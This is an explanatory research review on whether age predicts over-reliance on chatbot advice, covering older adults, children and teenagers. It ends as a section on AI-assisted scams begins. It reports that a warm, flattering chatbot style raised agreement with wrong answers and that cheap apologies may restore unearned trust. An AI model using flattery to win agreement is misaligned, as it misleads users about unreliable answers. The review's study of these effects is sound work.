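Nobody has shown that age predicts who follows a chatbot's advice. In an experiment in Japan, older people were somewhat more likely than students to change their minds after reading an argument from ChatGPT, but the argument concerned moral dilemmas that have no agreed right answer. Researchers who planted errors in a chatbot's answers have mostly tested a single age group or left age out of the analysis.

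### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. The Kobe University team recruited people who had taken part in its earlier studies of ageing.

Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch that diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge to his death. Participants rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save five, from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). As in earlier research, most accepted pulling the switch (65%) and few accepted pushing the man (27%).

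An experimenter then reminded participants of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it. The researchers had generated four arguments in autumn 2024, one for each side of each dilemma, so everyone who held the same view saw the same text. Each argument gave reasons from five perspectives and avoided appeals to emotion. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the dilemma again. The researchers counted a reversal if the rating moved from one half of the scale to the other.

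| | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed in the switch dilemma | 13 of 56 (23%) | 29 of 74 (39%) |
| Reversed in the footbridge dilemma | 18 of 56 (32%) | 30 of 74 (41%) |
| Confidence in first judgement, switch (1–5) | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Confidence in first judgement, footbridge (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Trust in the social benefit of AI (5–35) | 23.5 | 23.1 |

Older participants reversed more often in both dilemmas, but when the researchers analysed the two together, the age difference had a p-value of .08. If age made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 8 out of 100 experiments, which is above the conventional limit of 5.

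The sample was too small to rule out a difference. By the team's calculation, it could reliably detect only odds ratios of about 3.45 or more, and the raw figures give 2.1 for the switch dilemma and 1.4 for the footbridge. The 16-point gap in the switch dilemma has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to about 30 points.

Older participants changed their ratings more overall (p = .03), with age accounting for about 4% of the variation in the size of the change. The difference came almost entirely from the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, the two groups changed their ratings by about the same amount (p = .62). The size of the change can reflect a softened view even when the rating doesn't cross the middle of the scale, which may be why it shows an age difference that the reversals don't.

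However, the paper defines the measure in two ways. The methods section defines it as the second rating minus the first, and the results section as the absolute difference, which ignores direction. With an absolute difference, a person who disliked the argument and moved from 4 to 6 would count as changing by two points, the same as someone who moved from 4 to 2. If the researchers used the absolute difference, part of the older group's larger change could be resistance to ChatGPT.

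### Confidence, cognition and trust

Older participants were more confident in their first judgements than the students, and since confident people were generally less likely to reverse, one would expect the older group to reverse less. When Tamura and colleagues held confidence and several other factors constant in the switch dilemma, the odds ratio for age rose from 2.1 to 4.6. This estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 15.5). It also depends on separating the effect of age from that of experience with LLMs, which 84% of the students but only 12% of the older group had used before.

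The researchers measured cognitive ability with a standard intelligence test on a separate day. In the footbridge dilemma, older people who reversed had lower scores on nine of the test's ten parts than older people who didn't. Across both age groups, a person whose IQ was 15 points lower had about two and a half times the odds of reversing. In the switch dilemma, cognitive scores were not clearly linked to reversing in either group.

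The results don't clearly show that weaker reasoning makes older people easier for ChatGPT to persuade. The age gap was clearest in the switch dilemma, where cognitive scores didn't predict reversals. The scores did predict reversals in the footbridge dilemma, but there was no clear age gap there. IQ is also scored relative to people of the same age, so a low score doesn't show that someone has declined. The older group had an average IQ of 116, above the norm of 100, so a more typical group might show a stronger link between scores and reversals.

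Tamura and colleagues offer another explanation for the result in the switch dilemma. Most participants had accepted pulling the switch, so most read arguments from ChatGPT that killing one person is wrong whatever the benefits. Earlier research suggests that older people give such moral rules more weight than younger people do. The older participants may therefore have changed their minds because ChatGPT raised a consideration they already cared about.

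The two age groups reported almost the same trust in AI, so trust couldn't explain a difference between them. People with more trust were also not clearly more likely to reverse. By contrast, Colombatto and colleagues found that when 410 people answered general-knowledge questions with advice from an LLM, those who took its advice more often also said they trusted it more, both on the task (a correlation of 0.58) and in general (0.41).

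These results conflict less than they appear to. The Kobe questionnaire asked about AI in general, with statements such as "AI generally produces correct results", and believing that AI gets facts right gives people little reason to follow its advice on a moral question, such as whether to push a man off a bridge. The Kobe sample was also small, and its confidence interval for the switch dilemma is consistent with a person whose trust is one standard deviation above average having up to twice the odds of reversing. Both studies measured trust after the task, so taking the advice may have raised the trust people reported.

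### Changing one's mind is not over-reliance

Philosophers still disagree about trolley problems after decades of debate, so nobody can mark the participants' final answers as right or wrong. A woman of 74 who reads five reasons against her view, finds two of them convincing and moves from 4 to 3 has responded reasonably to a good argument. A student who keeps his answer may have weighed the reasons carefully or ignored them.

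If the switch dilemma has a right answer, ChatGPT would have pushed participants who were right towards error and those who were wrong towards the truth, because it argued against whatever each had said. The reversal rate counts both kinds of change, so a group with a high rate could be gullible, open-minded or both.

A researcher could tell these apart by varying the quality of the argument. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, Landes and colleagues did this with moral advice from AI, and people rarely adopted advice that came with bad reasons. The Kobe team used only carefully reasoned arguments. It would be much more worrying if older participants also reversed after reading nonsense and the students didn't.

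The experiment also had no group that received the same arguments from a human, so the published figures don't establish whether the age gap is specific to ChatGPT. Suppose other participants had read the identical text from a philosophy teacher, and 39% of the older people and 23% of the students had again reversed in the switch dilemma. The gap would then have little to do with AI, because older people would be more responsive to arguments in general, or more polite to whoever presents them. If the gap had disappeared with the teacher, something about ChatGPT would have caused it.

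Tamura and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis that found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people discussing reasoning questions went along with LLM advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Neither result shows whether the difference between AI and human advisers changes with age.

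Every participant read a counterargument, so there is also no comparison with people who were simply asked twice. Some people torn between 3 and 4 would cross the middle of the scale just because an experimenter asked them again. In the Kobe experiment, the experimenter also repeated participants' first answers and had them read a rebuttal aloud, which some may have taken as a hint to change their answer. The 39% and 23% therefore include an unknown number of people whom ChatGPT did not persuade.

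### Judging medical answers

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot to 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The chatbot's answers were accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five.

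Participants were fairly good at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. On average across the exchanges, 75% agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate. If agreement counts as acceptance, this gives a pooled d′ of about 1.4. The most convincing wrong answer was about a headache, and 36% of participants thought it was accurate. Tone made little difference, because people generally found the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative.

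Age did not predict how much participants trusted the advice (p = .333). On a seven-point scale, the oldest group (55 and over) trusted it an estimated quarter of a point or so less than the youngest (18–24), with a confidence interval from 0.7 points less to 0.2 points more. Inaccuracy lowered trust by two points, so any effect of age on average trust was probably much smaller.

But the analysis estimated a single age effect across all 15 answers, so it did not test whether age changed how well people distinguished accurate answers from inaccurate ones. If older participants had trusted the wrong answers a little more and the right ones a little less, the differences could have cancelled out in the average. The study also provides little evidence about old age, because only 19 participants were 55 or over and the researchers had aimed to recruit nobody above 65.

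Another reason for caution is that Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without asking a clinician. The participants also had no symptoms and were reporting what they would do about somebody else's chest pain, so they faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

### Warmth, trust and a missing age result

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants aged 19 to 78 could check a chatbot's answers online and earned a small bonus for each question they answered correctly. One of the chatbot's wrong answers was that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins.

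Some participants saw a warm chatbot and others saw a neutral one with the same factual content. The warm version began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to "dive in" further. When the chatbot was wrong, people who saw the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it as people who saw the neutral one. People whose trust was one standard deviation above average also had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, compared with people of average trust.

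The estimated effect of warmth on agreement with the chatbot was almost as large when the chatbot was right (a coefficient of 0.66) as when it was wrong (0.72). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the second effect was statistically significant, but the first narrowly missed significance. The simplest interpretation is that warmth makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether or not it is right, and there is no sign that it makes them worse at spotting errors.

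Yazan and colleagues left age out of their models, so their paper doesn't show whether older participants accepted more of the wrong answers. One reason was that older people scored lower on chatbot literacy, a self-rating of familiarity with terms related to AI, and the researchers wanted to avoid including overlapping variables. But the correlation was only −0.20, so age and literacy share about 4% of their variation, and a statistical model can easily separate variables that overlap so little. Their other reason was earlier evidence that age makes no significant difference to whether people use chatbots to look things up, but that doesn't show whether age affects their belief in what they find.

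Age might affect errors through literacy, and the published numbers allow a rough estimate of that effect. When the chatbot was wrong, people with literacy one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the right answer. Combined with the weak correlation between age and literacy, this implies that being one standard deviation older would lower those odds by about 8%. Age might have a larger effect through other factors, such as general knowledge or patience, and some of these could favour older people.

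Most people who started the survey quit when they had to install the extension that tracked their browsing. A 75-year-old who installed it was probably either very comfortable with computers or not very cautious. Even if the researchers published the missing age result, it might not apply to other people of that age.

### When older people rely less

The clearest sign that reliance falls with age comes from a study of a prediction algorithm, not a chatbot. Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, asked 216 British adults to make 40 predictions. Half were about whether a patient had cardiovascular disease, based on facts such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and half were about whether a football team had won at home, based on match statistics. Participants earned £0.20 for each correct answer. When their prediction differed from the algorithm's, they saw the algorithm's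 prediction and could switch to it.

People switched in 45% of these cases. The chance of switching fell by 0.36 percentage points for each year of age, with confidence, personality and other factors held constant. If the trend is steady, a 55-year-old would switch about 11 percentage points less often than a 25-year-old. Participants were 34 on average, so the study provides little evidence about people over 65.

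Kornowicz and Thommes did not report switching by age separately for right and wrong predictions, so the data can't show whether the older participants' reluctance to switch helped them. Across all ages, when a participant and the algorithm disagreed, the algorithm was right 62% of the time, but participants' final answers were right only 47% of the time. These figures imply that people switched in about 44% of cases when the algorithm was right and 46% when it was wrong, so as a group they could not tell its good advice from its bad advice.

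If that was true at every age, older participants avoided some wrong answers by switching less, but missed a larger number of right ones. On average, they would have done better by always following the algorithm. Their lower reliance may therefore have been a disadvantage in this task, although it would help with a system that is usually wrong.

*When AI Persuades* (2026), a rare comparison across age groups, measured people's trust in an AI when its explanations were sound and when they were deliberately misleading. Misleading explanations reduced trust significantly in all the older age groups, and by more than in the youngest group. Older people also based their trust more often on what they already knew, which could help them notice when an explanation makes no sense.

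This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry about older people and AI. However, the study measured stated trust, and a 60-year-old could give a dubious explanation a low trust rating and still accept the answer that came with it.

### Age and advice from other people

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before chatbots existed. In a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, a sample's average age did not predict how far its members moved towards advice. The researchers had reasons to expect that older people would give advice more weight, since some research suggests that people deliberate less and trust others more as they age.

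Comparing average ages can miss differences between age groups, because a study whose participants average 40 may include people of 20 and 60 who behave quite differently. The analysis was also intended to cover ages 18 to 65, so it provides little evidence about people over 65.

In *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, Leon, Weidemann and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly. They showed 156 Australians aged 19 to 88 photographs of jars and asked how many coins each held. Participants later saw each jar again with their own estimate and a piece of advice, and could revise their answer. They did not know where the advice came from, or that it was always within 5% of the correct number.

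| | Young (19–38) | Middle-aged (40–64) | Older (65–88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| How accurate the advice seemed (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

All three age groups moved about two thirds of the way towards the advice (p = .612 for age). The spread of the scores gives a margin of error of about 0.10 for the difference between the young and older groups. A large age difference is therefore unlikely in this task, but a small one is still possible.

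In Leon and colleagues' coin task, older people rated the advice as less accurate than younger people did but used just as much of it. Their ratings alone might have wrongly suggested that they would resist the advice more. This may be the best available reason not to rely on surveys of older people's distrust of AI to predict how they will use its answers. However, the task involved no AI, and a number with no stated source may feel different from one in a chatbot's reply.

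A second experiment with the same task also found no age difference in how much advice people took. Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2025), in *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*, asked 132 adults aged 19 to 89 to recall something that had made them angry or grateful, or an ordinary weekday, before they used the advice. They expected older people to rely more on advice when they were busy controlling their anger, but couldn't test this because the recall exercise didn't produce the intended emotions.

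Leon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found otherwise. In it, older adults gave more weight to advice than young adults did and distinguished less between experts and novices. Novices influenced them especially strongly. For chatbots, this weaker distinction matters more than a difference in how much advice people take, because a chatbot can give expert advice on one question and novice advice on the next in the same tone. If older people pay less attention to an adviser's competence, how well they do could depend heavily on how good the chatbot is.

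The coin experiments couldn't detect over-reliance because the advice was always nearly right. Participants should have adopted almost all of it, but every age group relied on it too little.

### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would need people from several age groups, a chatbot whose errors the researchers know in advance, and choices that matter to participants. The researchers would also need to report results for right and wrong answers separately at each age. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to meet all of these conditions, although several meet some.

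Jones and colleagues tested LLM advice in conversations, which is close to how people really use chatbots. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an LLM for up to five minutes each, and the researchers controlled whether it argued for the right answer. Participants who never learned whether the answers were correct continued to accept advice from a consistently wrong LLM 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the wrong LLM's advice 21% of the time and the right one's 67%. But the participants in the first experiment were students with an average age of 21.6, and nobody knows whether 70-year-olds would learn from such feedback as quickly.

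Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI model they had chosen nearly always got these wrong. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and could decline to answer. Those without AI got 33% right, and those with access to its bad advice got 17% right. The main comparisons, between people with and without AI and with and without money at stake, don't show whether older participants were more or less likely to be misled.

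Two other results show how often people accept wrong answers, but not whether age matters. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with ordinary access to ChatGPT accepted 62% of its incorrect recommendations. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people followed a chatbot's correct advice 93% of the time and its wrong advice 80% of the time. This gives a d′, a measure of how well people told correct advice from wrong, of about 0.6, much lower than for the medical answers that Denecke and Gabarron showed people. Such large differences between tasks make it risky to compare students in one experiment with pensioners in another.

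Small samples are another obstacle. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports on 121 people recruited online, of whom only eight were 65 or older. If younger people accepted 35% of wrong answers and older people accepted 45%, an experiment that showed each person one wrong answer would need about 375 people in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing each person several wrong answers would reduce the number needed, but eight older people would still be too few.

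The experiment also needs participants between student and retirement age. With only students and pensioners, as in Kobe, researchers can't see whether a difference grows steadily with age, begins around 70 or separates people still in education from everyone else. The experiment should include a human adviser who gives the same right and wrong answers, for the reasons that apply to the trolley arguments.

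Real choices are the hardest condition to meet. Researchers can't wrongly tell a woman on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe and see whether she takes it. They can follow what people do after ordinary conversations. *Tailored to you* (Luettgau and colleagues) found that people reported acting on a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships, but in such cases it is often unclear whether the advice was wrong. A workable compromise is to plant errors in advice about low-stakes decisions, such as how participants spend part of their study payment, and to correct the errors before anyone leaves.

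Yarza Navarro-Schär lists how excessive and insufficient trust in AI are distributed across the lifespan as an open research question. Some of the data needed to start answering it may already exist. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment in which 400 people chose pension investments with recommendations from an AI, recorded participants' age bands but used them only as a statistical control. Yazan and colleagues have data on how people aged 19 to 78 responded to wrong answers, with nearly 600 responses in all, and could add age to their models without recruiting anyone.

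## Do children and teenagers notice when an AI is wrong?

Children as young as three take a robot's past mistakes into account when they decide whether to learn from it, and six- and seven-year-olds lose trust faster than adults do when a partner makes mistakes. But in these experiments, the children either already know the right answer or learn it immediately. People who ask a chatbot a real question usually don't have the right answer to compare with its reply. The few studies of schoolchildren using real chatbots suggest that the children miss many of the chatbots' failures.

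### Selective trust

*Selective trust* is a preference for learning from people who have been right before. In a typical experiment, one adult might call a ball a ball while another calls it a shoe. Both then name an object the child has never seen, and the researcher records whose word the child adopts. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) summarises research showing that four-year-olds choose the more accurate adult, even when both make mistakes. They trust a person who errs 20% of the time more than one who errs 80% of the time.

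In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) had 120 Singaporean children aged three to five watch a robot or an adult name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly, and then tested whether the children would accept new words from the same source. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the children considered past accuracy whether the source was a robot or a human, but the younger ones were more willing to learn from an inaccurate human than from an inaccurate robot.

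Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann's conference poster *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (2026) reports a similar change with age. Five-year-olds sided with an accurate robot, but three-year-olds hesitated to choose a competent robot over an incompetent human. These preliminary results suggest that very young children are more tolerant of mistakes by people than by machines.

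### A partner that starts making mistakes

The best comparison of children with adults comes from a word-guessing game. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) tested 168 American children aged four to seven and 168 adults with an average age of 34. In each of eight rounds, players saw a strange object and three made-up words. A partner on video, either a small humanoid robot or a young woman, suggested one of the words. The players then chose a word and immediately learned whether they and the partner were right.

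The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, some partners said "oops I made a mistake", others added an apology, and others gloated that they had given the wrong word on purpose. The game had six versions, each with 28 children and 28 adults. The table gives the range across versions.

| Share who followed the partner's suggestion | Children aged 4–7 | Adults |
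|---|---|---|
| Round 1, before any feedback | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| Round 6, after one mistake | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| Round 7, after two mistakes | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| Round 8, after three mistakes | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most players forgave one mistake, but after two the children abandoned the partner much more readily than the adults did. Flanagan and colleagues measured this by comparing how often each person followed the partner before and after learning of its first mistake. The rate fell by 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. Four- and five-year-olds did not clearly differ from either group.

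This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people simply become less gullible as they grow up. But although the six- and seven-year-olds were better at spotting a bad partner, they were also less likely than younger children to follow the partner while it was still right. Some of their scepticism was therefore general caution, which made them miss some correct answers.

The adults also had some reason to keep following the partner. By the last round, it had been right four times and wrong three times. On that record alone, its suggestion had a 57% chance of being right, compared with about 21% for each of the other two words. Adults who kept following it may have been choosing the most likely answer, while the children who stopped had noticed, or guessed, that something had changed.

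The adults who trusted the gloating woman are harder to defend. After she boasted twice of giving the wrong word, 54% of adults still took her next suggestion, compared with 7% of children. Adults can also be slow to stop trusting an LLM. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, an LLM adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time.

The comparison between children and adults has weaknesses. Flanagan and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and it combines results for the robot and the human partner, so it doesn't show that children are especially wary of machines. The children also played over a video call with a researcher who read out the results, while the adults played alone online and may have paid less attention. Most importantly, every player learned the correct answer after every round, whereas a child who asks a chatbot about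 volcanoes isn't told whether its answer was right.

When a robot and a woman gave the same apology, six- and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more. The estimate is very uncertain (odds ratio 3.3, confidence interval 1.1 to 10.2), but the result may matter for chatbots, which often apologise when users correct them. An apology that takes no effort could restore trust that the chatbot hasn't earned.

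### Explanations that explain nothing

Children find it harder to reject a poor answer when nobody marks it as wrong. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 310 American children aged four to six whom they would ask about five topics, such as why it rains and how fish breathe. The children chose between a voice assistant they knew, such as Alexa, and another child in one experiment, and between the assistant and a teacher in a second.

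The children then heard an explanation from each source and said which they liked. One explanation was always circular. For example, the circular explanation for why lights turn on was "because the switch is turned on, and it gives us light", while the better one mentioned electricity flowing through a circuit.

Most children preferred the voice assistant to both the other child and the teacher, and tended to call its explanations good even when they were circular. Children were about equally likely to call a teacher's circular explanations good or not very good.

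In the second experiment, more children sided with the assistant when it gave the better explanation. Six-year-olds favored the teacher more than four-year-olds did, which fits the greater caution of school-age children in the word game.

However, the comparison favoured the assistant. Children saw a picture of the device they knew best next to a picture of a teacher they had never met, and the researcher read both explanations aloud. Real teachers might have done better. The circular explanations were also uninformative rather than false, so a child who accepted one would learn nothing from it but would not be misinformed.

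### Teenagers using ChatGPT for science

Teenagers have the same difficulty with shallow answers. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (2025, revised March 2026), Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 an hour to solve six science problems with ChatGPT.

Each problem came with a suggested question for ChatGPT. Some were clear and specific, and others were vague. The pupils judged the suggestion, then used it or wrote their own question. They rated every answer from 1 (no useful information) to 3 (the information they needed), then explained the science in their own words. The researchers separately classed each answer as deep enough to help someone understand the problem or too shallow.

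| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Good answers that pupils rated useful | 75.9% |
| Shallow answers that pupils rated useful | 71.4% |
| Average sensitivity (d′) to the quality of answers | 0.07 |
| Average sensitivity (d′) to the quality of suggested questions | 0.19 |
| Pupils who asked any follow-up question | 14 of 63 |
| Final explanations that were right | 51% |

Neither average d′ was clearly above zero, the level of chance. But the scoring may understate how well the pupils judged the answers. The researchers counted an answer as rated "useful" if a pupil gave it a 2 or a 3, and a 2 meant that the information was general or incomplete, which is a fair description of a shallow answer. A pupil who gave a shallow answer a 2 had arguably judged it correctly, but the researchers counted this as a failure to notice the flaw.

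The researchers recorded 400 questions from 63 pupils, who each worked on six problems. Of these, 378 were opening questions, one per pupil for each problem, and only 22 were follow-ups. In at least 94% of cases, a pupil asked one question, read one answer and moved on. If many pupils did notice that an answer was incomplete, they rarely tried to complete it. They had about ten minutes for each problem, including the writing, so some may have been hurrying to finish.

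They also put little effort into the questions. When pupils judged a suggested question to be poor, they still used it 76% of the time. This mattered because the clear suggestions produced a good answer 84% of the time, compared with 39% for the pupils' own questions and 31% for the vague suggestions. Pupils who received more good answers also wrote more correct explanations, so their success depended partly on which suggestions they happened to get.

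Pupils with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling good answers from shallow ones (a standardised coefficient of −0.30) and good questions from poor ones (−0.39). Those who felt more confident about the subject beforehand were also worse at judging the answers. The researchers asked pupils how much they knew but didn't test them, so this finding doesn't show whether knowing some science helps. A single session with 63 pupils also cannot show whether enthusiasm makes teenagers less careful or careless teenagers enjoy AI more.

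The results also don't show that teenagers are worse at this than adults, since no adults took part. Abdelghani and colleagues compare their results to earlier findings about university students and other adults. The pupils used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper appeared, and newer models may answer vague questions more fully. The answers were shallow rather than false, so the experiment measured over-reliance in the sense of depending too much on ChatGPT. It provides little evidence of how often teenagers accept falsehoods.

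### A tutor that misses mistakes

A classroom study with a newer model came closer to testing whether children notice errors. In December 2025, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler gave 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 a voice tutor based on Google's Gemini 2.5 (*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, 2026). The pupils shared their screens with the tutor and talked to it for about 45 minutes while writing programs in Scratch, a language that uses coloured blocks that snap together.

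Before the lesson, one of the researchers tested the tutor in a quiet room, using errors typical of pupils. It failed to address the existing error in 8 of 51 relevant replies (16%). With real children, it failed in about 370 of 603 relevant replies (61.5%), or about 16 per child.

The pupils had watched a video warning that the tutor could be wrong, and their teacher had encouraged them to question it. Afterwards, nine children (39%) still said they trusted its answers to always be correct, and only seven (30%) reported noticing mistakes. With a sample this small, the true shares among similar pupils could easily be 20 points higher or lower. But it is striking that so few reported a mistake when the tutor had failed so often.

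Children may have missed the tutor's errors partly because they were mostly omissions. When a friendly voice suggests the next step, a child has no reason to suspect that it has overlooked a bug unless the program visibly goes wrong, for example when the cartoon cat walks the wrong way. Even then, a beginner may blame their own program rather than the tutor. An adult learning Scratch for the first time might do no better, but the study included no adults for comparison.

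The word "trust" may also mean something different to children. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 American pupils, from second grade to high school, built their own chatbots. Of the 34 chatbots that pupils aged 10 to 13 built for fun, five were designed to give wrong answers and another five talked nonsense. One pupil called two chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including one the pupil had built to be wrong, because both did what they were meant to do. A child who thinks this way could tell a researcher that they trust a chatbot without believing its answers.

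Pupils in the workshops could also set how confident their chatbot sounded, from 1 to 3. The average was about 2.7 in elementary school, 2.6 in middle school and 2.3 in high school. High-school pupils also more often had their chatbots explain the chatbots' limits. Younger children may think that sounding sure is a sign of being right. But one middle-school pupil turned confidence "way up" on a chatbot that gave wrong answers and chose a medium setting for one meant to help with schoolwork, so at least some children know that a chatbot can sound confident and be wrong. The evidence for an age difference is tentative, because the age groups attended different kinds of workshop and the high-school pupils built only 17 chatbots.

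### Whom would children rather ask?

Children don't need to spot a chatbot's mistakes about their health if they ask a doctor instead, and most say they would. *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student presentation by Murugavel and Girouard at the University of Michigan, reports on 125 children aged 7 to 14 who chose between pairs of sources for questions about their own health. They chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but an ordinary grown-up over a chatbot only 60% of the time.

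The results are preliminary. The second figure is more useful because few children can reach a doctor in the evening, so they must often choose between a chatbot and a parent. Given that choice, two in five chose the chatbot. Some children said that a chatbot is fast but can't feel or sympathise, which is a reason to prefer a person but doesn't help them judge whether the chatbot's answer is right.

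Children's preferences also depend on the question. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025) asked 164 children aged 7 to 10 whether Google or a person would better answer questions about past, present and future events (*Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*). An earlier report on 80 children, *Children's Judgments About Asking for Past, Present, and Future Information from Google*, found that they favoured Google for all three, and most often for the future, although they recognised that both sources were least able to answer questions about it.

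This research compared a search engine with "a person", which is a vague alternative. Together with the voice-assistant experiments, it suggests that children see technology as a good source of facts and doctors as a good source of medical advice. That division is sensible, but it could leave them less alert to a chatbot's errors about history or science, where they expect it to be right.

### Practice with obvious errors

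Children check more carefully after catching a source making mistakes. In Orticio and colleagues' first experiment, 60 children aged four to six judged statements about animals in an e-book. For half the children, every statement was true. For the others, 4 of the 12 were plainly false, such as a claim that zebras have red and green stripes.

The e-book then claimed that all "zorpies", a species of alien, have three eyes under their glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies, and children could remove as many pairs of glasses as they liked before deciding whether the claim was true. Children who had heard false statements checked 6.6 zorpies on average, compared with 2.2 for those who had heard only true ones. Some children checked all 20, which raised the average, and the typical difference between the groups was only one or two zorpies.

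In a second experiment, 62 children aged four to seven heard the statements as results from a mock search engine, each in a different voice. The more false statements they had heard, the more zorpies they checked, and this effect was stronger in the older children.

All the zorpies did have three eyes, so the extra checking found no exceptions. But if two of the 20 had been two-eyed, a child who checked two zorpies would have had a 19% chance of finding at least one of them, and a child who checked seven would have had a 59% chance.

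Orticio and colleagues argue that adults who shield children from all false information may make them too trusting. Their results support a narrower claim, that *obvious* errors make children more careful a few minutes later. A chatbot's errors are often subtle, and a child who doesn't notice them won't learn caution from them. Children in the experiments could also check a claim with a single tap, whereas a child who doubts a chatbot's account of the Roman army has to know where to look.

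Older children also trusted wrong answers in an early workshop with ChatGPT. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 26 American middle-school girls screenshots of five answers, three of them wrong. The girls judged the wrong answers correct 59% of the time. They found neat formatting and visible working persuasive, and one trusted a set of instructions because the steps were numbered.

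One of the errors was the product of 32,874 and 34,918, which the paper gives as 1,147,010. A rough estimate would have exposed it, since 30,000 times 30,000 is 900 million. In one of the two groups, a few girls began to multiply the numbers by hand and others followed their example. Only 36% of that group called the answer correct, compared with 67% of the other group, where few tried. The girls could catch the error if they thought to check.

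The girls had trusted ChatGPT, but they became disillusioned when they learned the answers. One asked why anyone should trust it with medical questions if it couldn't do a multiplication. That is a reasonable worry. However, the researchers didn't give the girls a second set of answers to check, so it's unclear whether they had become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious of everything. Today's chatbots rarely get such multiplications wrong, so a teacher repeating the lesson would need less obvious mistakes.

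In a more recent study, *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025), 109 Greek 16-year-olds spent eight hours using ChatGPT-5 in class in autumn 2025, including on tasks Sivenas had designed to make it give false answers. In later interviews with 36 of them, many said they now used AI only for subjects they knew well enough to check. If they stick to this, they will avoid many errors but will also give up much of what a chatbot could teach them. But these are the students' own accounts, and Sivenas did not measure how many false answers they caught.

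Other teenagers notice errors but still trust the chatbot. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), Chinese middle-school students described chatbots that invented references and distorted facts about literature and history. Many blamed the way they had worded their questions. One said that after repeated wrong answers they would open a new chat and rephrase the question. Wording does matter, as the French pupils' results show, but a student who blames every error on the question has no reason to check the next answer against another source.

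## Are older people more easily deceived by AI-assisted scams?

In most experiments, older people are worse than younger ones at telling AI-generated faces and voices from real ones, but this doesn't mean they are easier to scam. In a direct comparison, people around 70 caught almost exactly the same share of scam emails as students did. Official fraud statistics can't show whether older people are easier to deceive, because the figures also depend on how often criminals target people and how much money people have.

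### Three kinds of deception

"AI scam" can mean at least three things. A criminal may use an LLM to write an email, and the victim may never know or care that software wrote it. An AI may pose as a person, for example by phoning in a grandson's cloned voice or chatting for weeks as an admirer. Or someone may ask a chatbot whether an investment is sound and believe a wrong answer, even though nobody is pretending to be someone else.

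Strictly speaking, a scam involves over-reliance on AI only when the victim misplaces trust in a chatbot they chose to use. A woman who wires bail money after hearing a clone of her grandson's voice thinks she is trusting him, not an AI. But in all three cases, the victim judges by signs such as fluent prose, a warm tone or a familiar voice, which AI can now produce at almost no cost. Checking with a source that the message didn't supply protects against all three. In each case, people can also trust too little as well as too much. Someone who hangs up on every caller won't be fooled by a cloned voice, but will miss genuine calls from relatives.

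### Scam emails

When the news agency Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested AI-written scam emails on 108 older volunteers, about 11% clicked.

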